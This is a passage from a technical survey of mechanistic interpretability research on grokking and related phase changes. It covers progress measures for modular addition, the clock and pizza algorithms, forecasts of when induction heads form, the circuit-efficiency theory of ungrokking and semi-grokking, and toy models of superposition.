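A network with only the frequency k = 14 could barely distinguish 25 from 17, because their scores differ by less than 0.002, but the other frequencies separate the two.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete, though the algorithm is a discovery rather than a prediction. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

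### Restricted and excluded loss

To find out when the network learned the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues later calculated two extra losses for each copy of the network saved during training.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the part of the output scores that belongs to the key frequencies. If it is low, the circuit already works, even if other parts of the network outweigh its effect on the full output.

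Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five key frequencies and keeping everything else. Memorised answers have no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the frequencies, and removing five should affect them little. If excluded loss is high, the network has come to rely on the circuit that uses the key frequencies, even for pairs it once memorised.

The two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide training into three phases:

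- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall. Test loss and restricted loss stay high.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training loss and test loss stay flat.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes the memorised answers, which the network no longer needs, and test loss suddenly drops.

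Restricted loss starts falling thousands of epochs before test accuracy improves, which suggests that the network builds the circuit well before the improvement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai and colleagues, describes the leftover memorised answers as noise that hampers the general algorithm until cleanup removes them. The early fall in restricted loss also counts against an earlier suggestion that a grokking network searches at random until it finds a general solution, because random search would not produce such a fall.

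### Why the two measures are not forecasts

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss at epoch 3,000 only because they had already seen the network at epoch 40,000 and knew which frequencies to keep. Those frequencies vary with the random starting weights. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. To avoid this problem for excluded loss, the team mentions removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the largest result. An observer would still have to know in advance that the network would learn this kind of algorithm.

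Neither measure has a threshold for grokking. In all five runs with the original set-up, the networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times. The team acknowledges that it cannot predict when grokking will happen.

Further experiments confirmed that other networks learn the same algorithm. The four additional runs each used three or four key frequencies and went through the same three phases. The team then varied the amount of training data, added a second layer, changed the modulus to 53 and 109, and replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Every network that had weight decay and learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm, though the fit was not always as good. The cosines accounted for between 64% and 99% of the variance in these networks' output scores.

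Grokking occurred less consistently than the algorithm. Networks with modulus 53 grokked only when the team raised weight decay from 1 to 5. With modulus 401, networks either generalised immediately or never did. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since memorising a larger training set requires a more complex solution, while the circuit's complexity stays the same. The next section covers the theory of circuit efficiency, which derives predictions from this idea.

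### Clocks and pizzas

Even on modular addition, the algorithm a network used depended on its architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, now known as the clock, while a transformer with its attention fixed at a constant value used a different algorithm.

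The clock algorithm has to multiply values that come from a and b, which attention makes easy. Without attention, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4 o'clock, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

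The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the score reflects this:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this network's scores depended on a − b, so the formula's fit to that pattern is partly accommodation. They then ran a harder test by restricting the network to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm implies, while the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the restricted network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Unexpectedly, the standard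 transformer's scores varied with a + b, which the clock algorithm does not predict, and the team could only conjecture why.

"The Clock and the Pizza" does not overturn the original analysis for the kind of network that Nanda and colleagues studied. But small changes in a network's width or attention strength can abruptly switch it between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

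### Other operations, other explanations

Multiplication seemed to need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two new measures and finds that one tracks grokking well for modular addition and the other for modular multiplication. Other researchers had concluded that networks multiply using all the frequencies, which would make a short list of key frequencies useless.

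*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that conclusion to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. A network that relabels numbers by their exponents can therefore multiply by adding. When the analysis uses the same relabelling, the network again has only a few important frequencies. A researcher using the wrong coordinates would have missed this structure, and a progress measure based on those coordinates would probably not have detected the network's progress.

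A dispute about how networks compose permutations is harder to resolve. The network receives two reorderings of five or six items and must output the result of applying one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. This generalises the clock, where the matrices are rotations.

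In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron receives only a few distinct input values, and that these values sort the reorderings into classes. Some neurons distinguish odd from even reorderings. Others help rule out a particular item being in a particular position. With five items, there are 25 pairs of item and position, which together identify any reordering.

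The networks' correct answers fit both explanations. Stander and colleagues conclude that even in such a simple and well-understood setting, it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions to modular addition share a single abstract algorithm. This may well be right, but restricted loss still wouldn't be a general tool, because calculating it requires knowing exactly which frequencies a particular network uses.

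### Restricted and excluded loss on a parity task

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tried the two measures on a different task. Their networks had to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 47 had the same parity (both odd or both even). On a grid of all possible pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard. They computed restricted loss after keeping only the checkerboard pattern in the network's outputs, and excluded loss after removing that pattern.

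In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole delay before test loss fell, which lasted at least 5,000 epochs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss also rose only near the transition, and a measure of the checkerboard in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until then. Grokking evidently does not always involve the long period of hidden circuit formation seen in modular addition.

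Four runs is a small sample, and Lin and Wang chose their runs because they showed a long wait before a sharp transition. Of the 1,000 networks they trained on this task, 105 met their criteria. Networks that improve more gradually might give more warning.

Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of grokking by changing weight decay for 500 epochs and then restoring it. Early in the wait before grokking, these temporary changes shifted its timing in no consistent order. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought grokking forward and weaker weight decay delayed it. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the networks reached 90% accuracy. It is evidence about how training works, but it is not a practical warning, because Lin and Wang had to train each altered copy until it grokked to detect the pattern, which for one run meant 3,310 copies.

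### Warning signs that need no mechanism

Other researchers look for signals that don't depend on knowing the algorithm. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates the network on one small batch of training data and then another, and compares the result with using the same two batches in the opposite order. The difference, which Xu calls the commutator defect, is large when the loss curves sharply around the network's current weights.

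Xu tested this on SCAN, a task where a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on a task where it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs. Amplifying it made networks grok about 32% sooner on SCAN and about 50% sooner on brackets.

With slow learning rates, the signal came when only 3–10% of the time to grokking had passed. That sounds impressive, but an alarm so early gives little idea of when grokking will happen. Xu fits a formula to the SCAN runs:

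warning time = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18

The formula cannot hold for long runs, because above about 40,000 steps it gives a warning time longer than the run. The slowest SCAN run took about 115,000 steps. Even a perfect signal of this kind would not confirm any account of what the network computes, because the calculation does not involve one.

Different measures also change at very different times. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) cites work by Achyuthan Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure settles about 1,700 steps before grokking on average. Truong's own measure, effective rank, settles long after grokking. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its inputs, and many researchers take it as a sign of how complex the learned solution is.

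In Truong's simpler networks, effective rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. In one comparison, two settings had almost the same rank at the transition, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42 and the second had fallen to about 12. Someone who measured only at the transition would have concluded that the setting made no difference. In transformers, rank at grokking was closer to its final value, at 1.3 to 1.5 times. Researchers testing a prediction about the finished circuit therefore need to check that the measurement has stopped changing.

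### A formula for when induction heads form

Induction heads also appear suddenly, and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple relationship between their timing and two settings that developers choose before training. One is the batch size B, the number of texts the model processes before each update. The other is the context size C, the number of tokens in each text. The formula is:

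updates until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this puts the appearance of induction heads at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 texts per update, it puts it at about 780 updates, or just over 400 million tokens. Induction heads therefore appear after fewer updates but more tokens when batches are larger. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

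The correlation between the formula's values and the observed ones is 0.986. But Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to those observations, so this is accommodation rather than prediction. They later trained six of the configurations with two new sets of random starting weights, but refitted the formula for each set instead of testing the original. The correlation also covers a very wide range of settings, so it can be high even if individual values are far off. The formula uses no data from the training run, so it could be used to make real forecasts, but someone would have to record them before the run.

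Their other experiments are more closely related to the mechanism. An induction head helps only if pairs of tokens recur, so they trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often a token repeated and how reliably the same token followed it. Models failed to form induction heads when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. Induction heads also failed to form in models trained on ordinary text when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Someone who understood the circuit would expect results like these, but not the exact boundary.

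### Blind forecasts of individual runs

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) tried to predict individual runs from the structure of the circuit. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so the appearance of that earlier head might signal that an induction head will form.

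Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, identical except for their random starting weights. The alarm was meant to predict a large, sustained improvement in copying repeated sequences, and it was triggered when a first-layer head gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe could therefore count false alarms, which most earlier work on warning signs had not done.

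The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarms went off in almost exactly the same order (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm typically went off 975 steps before a model learned to copy, about 15% of the training time. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically triggered only 50 steps ahead, so it was detecting the change as it happened. None of the 15 blocked models set off the alarm.

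Howe then finalized the rule, which forecast that the event would occur 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training any of the test models. In a wider model with less repetition in its text, all ten events fell inside the forecast interval. In a new artificial language, nine of ten did. The six blocked models trained alongside them produced no false alarms.

Two further experiments broke the rule, as they were designed to. In the first, Howe built a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without induction. The early head then formed in models that could never learn induction, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten. A stricter alarm, which also required the first signs of copying, gave no false alarms in either this language or the original.

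In the second, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm had always come about 84% of the way to the event. A new rule predicted the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it passed a third blind test, in which all five events fell inside the interval. However, the new rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the old interval is 300 steps wide, while the new one runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, which is most of the range in which the original 30 events fell.

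Howe had less success predicting grokking. In 466 existing runs, some measures gave long warnings, and one forecaster passed a test on new runs with a typical lead of 18,000 steps. But one group of networks developed the right internal structure and still could not generalise. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking, and no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Another measure had seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning but failed when Howe retested it. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to training, not the approach of grokking. The kind of hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to whether a network will grok at all.

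### How the three main attempts compare

| Question | Restricted and excluded loss | Induction-head formula | Previous-token alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the result? | No | No | Yes, in the three blind tests |
| Follows from the mechanism? | Yes | Loosely | The order does, the length of the gap does not |
| Who ran the test? | The same team, then Lin and Wang on another task | The same team | The same person |
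| New models or data? | New networks, then a new task | New runs, but with the formula refitted | New models, a new language and a new learning rate |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, and it gave little warning on the parity task | Not as tested | Yes, and the first version did |

Howe's forecasts are the only ones here that meet the strict standard on timing. Their record is public and dated, although it is in Howe's own repository, not an independent registry. The forecasts also depend on the mechanism in a way a rival account would struggle to match, because someone who didn't know how the induction circuit works would have no particular reason to watch for a head that attends to the previous token. Watching the loss gives almost no advance warning.

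The circuit explains why the alarm comes first but not why it comes 84% of the way through, and Howe offers only a hypothesis about that. All the blind tests used two-layer models and artificial languages. Applying the method to another ability would require first finding the circuit behind it, and nobody has done that for most abilities of large language models.

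## Ungrokking and semi-grokking, two behaviours derived before they were seen

No progress measure reliably predicts when a network will grok, but a theory of why networks grok has correctly predicted how they can behave when they have too little data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, which they called ungrokking. They also predicted that a network trained on an intermediate amount of data might generalise only partly, which they called semi-grokking. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour, and their experiments at Google DeepMind found both.

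### Why a network would stop memorising

The theory assumes that a network can fit its training examples with two kinds of circuit. A memorising circuit stores the answers and fails on new examples, while a generalising circuit computes the answers, as the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition does.

Training continues to change a network even after it gets every training example right. The network converts its output scores into probabilities, so a higher score for the right answer brings that answer's probability closer to 1 and lowers the loss slightly. Larger weights give higher scores, but weight decay penalises large weights:

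total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce scores of a given size. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second, and test accuracy then rises.

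Explaining the delay also requires assuming that networks learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vikrant Varma suggested that this is because the generalising circuit's parts depend on each other, as Reddy argued for induction heads, whereas a network can memorise examples one at a time.

To check that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking, the team simulated two lookup tables. One was right on every example and the other only on the training examples, and training adjusted the strength of each. The simulation grokked, but test loss never fell when the generalising table had the higher parameter norm. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell along with training loss.

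### The critical dataset size

To explain why generalising should be more efficient, Varma and colleagues developed the idea, which Nanda and colleagues had also suggested, that only memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Each added example needs extra weight to memorise, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer.

With only a handful of examples, memorising should be very cheap. If it starts out more efficient than generalising, and the task has enough possible examples, the two must be equally efficient at some size in between. The team calls this the critical dataset size, and derives four predictions from the argument:

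1. **Efficiency.** The parameter norm needed for scores of a given size should rise with dataset size for memorising networks and stay constant for generalising ones.
2. **Ungrokking.** If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the cheaper option, so test accuracy should collapse. The collapse should be sharp, with networks just above the critical size keeping their accuracy.
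3. **Independence from weight decay.** Stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size. It may change how long ungrokking takes, but not the final test accuracy.
4. **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture of both circuits and get only some of the test examples right.

Semi-grokking is a weaker prediction than the others, and Varma and colleagues say that it is "not strictly implied" by their theory. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. The penalty grows with c², so if κ is 2 or more, the network does best by putting everything into the most efficient circuit. It then either groks or doesn't. If κ is less than 2, the best solution is a mixture in which each circuit's strength is proportional to

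P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

where P is the parameter norm that the circuit needs for scores of a standard size. In the team's simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising table needed twice the norm of the generalising one, so by this formula the generalising table should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong. Near the critical size the two norms are about equal, and so are the strengths. The theory doesn't say which case applies to a real network, so the team could have found no semi-grokking at all without having to give the theory up.

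### What the experiments found

The main experiments used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113, as Nanda and colleagues had. To measure the efficiency of memorising, the team trained networks on random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To measure the efficiency of generalising, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the output scores. As predicted, the norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones, though it also varied a lot with the random starting weights. The networks trained on random answers are only a stand-in, because memorising might require a different norm in a network that is also learning a rule.

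To test ungrokking, the team trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The results were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or combining permutations, and again reported clear ungrokking. On most of these tasks, the drop came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay.

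The critical dataset size can't be derived from the theory alone, as Varma acknowledged on AXRP, but the efficiency measurements give a rough estimate. In an interview for Arize AI's *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Rohin Shah estimated it at 500 to 1,000 pairs. The generalising networks usually had a parameter norm of 27 to 33, and the memorising networks reached that range at those dataset sizes. This fits the ungrokking runs, some of which ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. The agreement supports the theory more than the drop in test accuracy alone does, because it connects the drop to parameter norms measured in separate networks. However, Shah gave the estimate after the results were out.

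Semi-grokking was much harder to produce. Networks take far longer to grok as the dataset shrinks, so training from random weights at the estimated critical size was impractical. The team trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, hoping that the two circuits would be equally efficient in a few of them. At least six of the 200 networks clearly semi-grokked, and one of these ended at 83% test accuracy.

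Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time and then generalised completely. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. The team guesses that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, they had not settled into the lasting mixture of memorising and generalising that the theory describes. Training may not yet have produced a more efficient generalising circuit.

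The critical dataset size also depended on how a network was trained. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the ungrokked networks needed for the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

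### How new ungrokking was

Researchers have known since at least 1989 that a network often loses an old skill when it trains on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Varma said on AXRP that several reviewers asked how ungrokking was any different, so the team added a section to the paper in reply. There they accept that ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, but argue that their theory predicts much more about when it will happen.

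Catastrophic forgetting usually involves new examples that pull the weights in a different direction. In ungrokking there are no new examples, and the network already answers all the remaining ones correctly, so there is no obvious reason for it to change unless another solution can fit them with smaller weights. There is also no particular reason to expect ordinary forgetting to have a sharp threshold, or to end at the same accuracy at every strength of weight decay. The weight decay result seems the most novel of these, because weight decay drives the change, and one would naturally expect more of it to cause more forgetting.

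Ungrokking also counts against two other explanations of grokking. One is that the network finds the solution by random search, which Nanda and colleagues' results had already made less likely. The other is that it groks when it finds a good representation of the numbers. Varma pointed out that a grokked network already has both the representation and the solution, so neither explanation accounts for why it would lose them when examples are removed.

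The first stage of training used every pair, so the network had already trained on the pairs in the later test. This made the experiment closer to ordinary forgetting. An experiment that kept some pairs out of both stages would show more directly that the network had lost a general rule.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the theory is that some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues knew this and called their explanation incomplete. They suggested that the training algorithm also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why networks grok more slowly as weight decay gets weaker but can still grok without it.

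Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking differently. In lazy training, a network fits its examples while hardly changing its internal features, so it behaves like a linear model built on the features it started with. In rich training, it learns new features. They propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and only later learns the features it needs to generalise.

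They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm increased. They could also control the delay before generalization by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant made training lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed it. The same adjustment also controlled the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

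Their simplest task was learning a quadratic function of D inputs. In theory, a lazy network needs about D² examples for this, while a network that learns features needs only about D. They predicted from their account that grokking could occur between those sizes, and found that it did. A minimum dataset size for grokking therefore doesn't favour circuit efficiency over lazy training. Ungrokking might, because the lazy-to-rich account describes how a network acquires good features and gives no obvious reason why it would lose them.

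Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why grokking so often fails without weight decay, and traced many failures to rounding. To turn scores into probabilities, a network takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum. Once it has fitted the training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's exponential is so much larger than the others that adding them doesn't change the rounded sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the right answer's score leads by about 17. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the network stops learning from that example.

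Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change and no weight decay, networks grokked on modular addition, a parity task and a small set of handwritten digits, while their parameter norm rose substantially. A second change, which removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, made networks generalise with almost no delay. So one effect of weight decay in these experiments is to prevent a numerical failure, which is unrelated to competition between circuits.

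A rising norm doesn't rule out a preference for efficient circuits, though. Varma and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that, in certain idealised networks, training without weight decay tends to increase the right answer's lead in score relative to the size of the weights. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The result doesn't obviously extend to Kumar and colleagues' networks, which were trained to match fixed target values, so ever-larger scores would not have reduced their training loss.

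Researchers still disagree about which tasks require weight decay for grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) states that networks can grok without it on classification tasks but, as far as is known, not on regression tasks, where the output is a quantity. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task looks like a counterexample to the regression claim.

Varma agreed on AXRP that a network that has grokked without weight decay should also ungrok when its dataset becomes small enough, but he reported no test. Prieto and colleagues' modified networks would be good candidates for such a test, which could help settle how far the efficiency theory extends.

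### What later studies support and contradict

No outside team appears to have repeated the ungrokking or semi-grokking experiments, but several have studied the threshold and the role of weight decay.

Later experiments support the threshold. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that below a certain dataset size, small transformers memorise modular addition without generalising. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 networks for each of many combinations of modulus and dataset size. The change in the networks' internal representations was sharper for larger moduli and centred on training sets with 39–42% of all pairs.

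That is far above the 4–8% implied by Shah's estimate. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also puts the threshold higher, at about 25%. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. Singh and colleagues' longest runs had 30,000 iterations and Bi and colleagues' had 40,000 steps, whereas Varma and colleagues' network trained on 12% of the pairs needed about 18 million epochs to generalise fully. A threshold found in short runs may only show where grokking becomes too slow to observe.

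Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi got a network to generalise from 20% of the pairs, which is below their threshold, by training it on the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked on a different modulus. This worked even without weight decay. They say this refutes explanations based on weight decay. It does show that weight decay isn't necessary, but in their ordinary training runs with 30% of the pairs, networks grokked only with weight decay.

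In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters many times on each task. Success again depended sharply on the share of examples used for training, and individual networks rarely ended up between success and failure, which fits the rarity of semi-grokking. As weight decay increased, the share of networks that grokked rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. This doesn't contradict the third prediction, because that prediction concerns where a network ends up after unlimited training, but Ootani's runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs. Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of rounding, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 starting points. The six semi-grokked networks would therefore be more convincing if someone reproduced them on another machine.

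Very strong weight decay can prevent a network from fitting even its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes of 7,560 runs with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. In one run with strong weight decay, training accuracy reached 95% and then fell to 20%. The independence from weight decay can therefore hold only over a limited range. This run is not an example of ungrokking, because training accuracy stays perfect in ungrokking.

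It is less clear how dataset size affects the time a network takes to grok. Varma and colleagues say that the time grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and their theory doesn't explain why. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that in networks without attention the time grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/D², where D is the share of examples used for training. That formula gives a finite time for any dataset, so it can't hold for datasets too small for grokking to happen.

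*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares rules for updating weights, provides the best recent support for the role of weight decay. Networks trained in the ordinary way grokked modular addition. Networks trained with some other rules, including one that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, fitted the training data but still got almost no new pairs right after 15,000 epochs. The proposed explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that doesn't affect the training answers, while these rules keep putting it back. Across nine set-ups with three runs each, the amount of such weight left at the end completely separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't.

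### The five questions applied

Varma and colleagues published their predictions and results together, so there is no dated record of which came first. They also say that measurements of the two circuits during grokking helped them form the theory, so the theory did not precede all the experiments. But they searched for semi-grokking by training 200 networks for millions of epochs in a narrow range of dataset sizes, which is hard to explain unless they already expected to find it.

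The predictions follow from competition between circuits rather than from a detailed mechanism. Varma said on the AXRP podcast that the theory's assumption of fully independent circuits is "completely unrealistic", and the team doesn't know how the memorising circuit works. The third prediction is the hardest to derive from a rival theory.

The same team proposed the theory and ran all the direct tests. They tested ungrokking on ten tasks, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to modular addition, but all ten were small and artificial. They tested efficiency and semi-grokking only on modular addition. Varma doubts that semi-grokking will be easy to find in realistic networks, because they can usually do a task in many different ways with intermediate efficiency.

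The first three predictions could have failed. Networks could have kept their accuracy on the smaller datasets, or lost more of it under stronger weight decay. The theory helped the team discover semi-grokking, but failing to find it would not have refuted the theory.

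## Phase changes in toy models of superposition

Varma and colleagues derived their predictions by comparing the efficiency of two circuits. A similar comparison can show how a network should store its features when it has more features than dimensions.

A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may be able to use many more features than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, the interference does little harm because overlapping features are seldom active together.

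Earlier researchers had suspected that superposition explains why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that superposition happens, using networks small enough to analyse with algebra. The smallest network has a phase change that can be calculated by hand, but the team saw signs of sharp changes before doing the calculation.

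### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to squeeze it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back out. The bias b contains an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on the features, each weighted by that feature's importance.

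Without the ReLU, the best solution is to store the m most important features at right angles and leave out the rest. The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to the correct value, zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were dense, they gave the same result as a network without a ReLU. With sparser features, the networks stored more than five features, and the less important features went into superposition first, in opposite pairs.

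### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, one dimension and, for simplicity, no bias. Each feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r.

If W = [1, 0], the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected loss is rp/3.

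If W = [1, −1], the network stores the difference x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). It makes no error when only one feature is active. Both features are active with probability p². In that case, the output for the larger feature is too small by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller feature is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

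Superposition is cheaper than ignoring the second feature when

p < 2r/(1 + r)

A feature half as important as the first should go into superposition when p is below 2/3, and one a tenth as important only when p is below about 0.18. If r is greater than 1, dropping the first feature gives a lower loss (p/3) than dropping the second, so the condition becomes p < 2/(1 + r).

At r = 0.5 and p = 2/3, both arrangements have a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111. A compromise between them, W = [1, −0.5], has a higher loss, about 0.116. So as p falls past 2/3, the second weight in the arrangement with the lower loss jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest loss changes continuously, but its slope changes suddenly where the two loss curves cross, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

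Allowing a bias moves the boundary because the network can then output an ignored feature's average value, p/2, instead of zero. This reduces the loss from ignoring the feature to r(p/3 − p²/4). If the superposed features still have no bias, superposition gives a lower loss only when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). At r = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.44, compared with 0.67 when no bias is allowed. A bias can also reduce the loss for superposed features, so the real shift is somewhat smaller.

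### The calculated and measured diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. For the empirical map, they trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the calculated map, they computed the loss of three arrangements, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and marked the one with the lowest loss at each point. Both maps have a region where the network doesn't represent the second feature, one where it represents only the second feature and one where it represents both in superposition, with mostly sharp boundaries between them. The maps for three features in two dimensions also broadly agree.

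The paper indicates that the team saw signs of a phase change before they calculated one. They noticed that features in the larger networks seemed to change abruptly from one kind of storage to another, suspected a phase change, and designed the two-feature experiment to isolate it. The existence of a phase change was therefore not a novel prediction. The exact position of the boundaries might have been, but the paper doesn't establish this. It presents the calculation after the experiment, as something to compare with it, and the list of contributions credits Chris Olah with running the experiments and Martin Wattenberg with introducing the calculation, but gives no dates.

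The calculation and the trained networks also use the same formula, artificial data and loss. Their agreement shows that training usually finds the arrangement with the lowest loss instead of getting stuck in a worse one, and that the researchers' list of arrangements was roughly complete, either of which could have been false. But it isn't evidence that the assumptions hold in real networks, which the next section considers.

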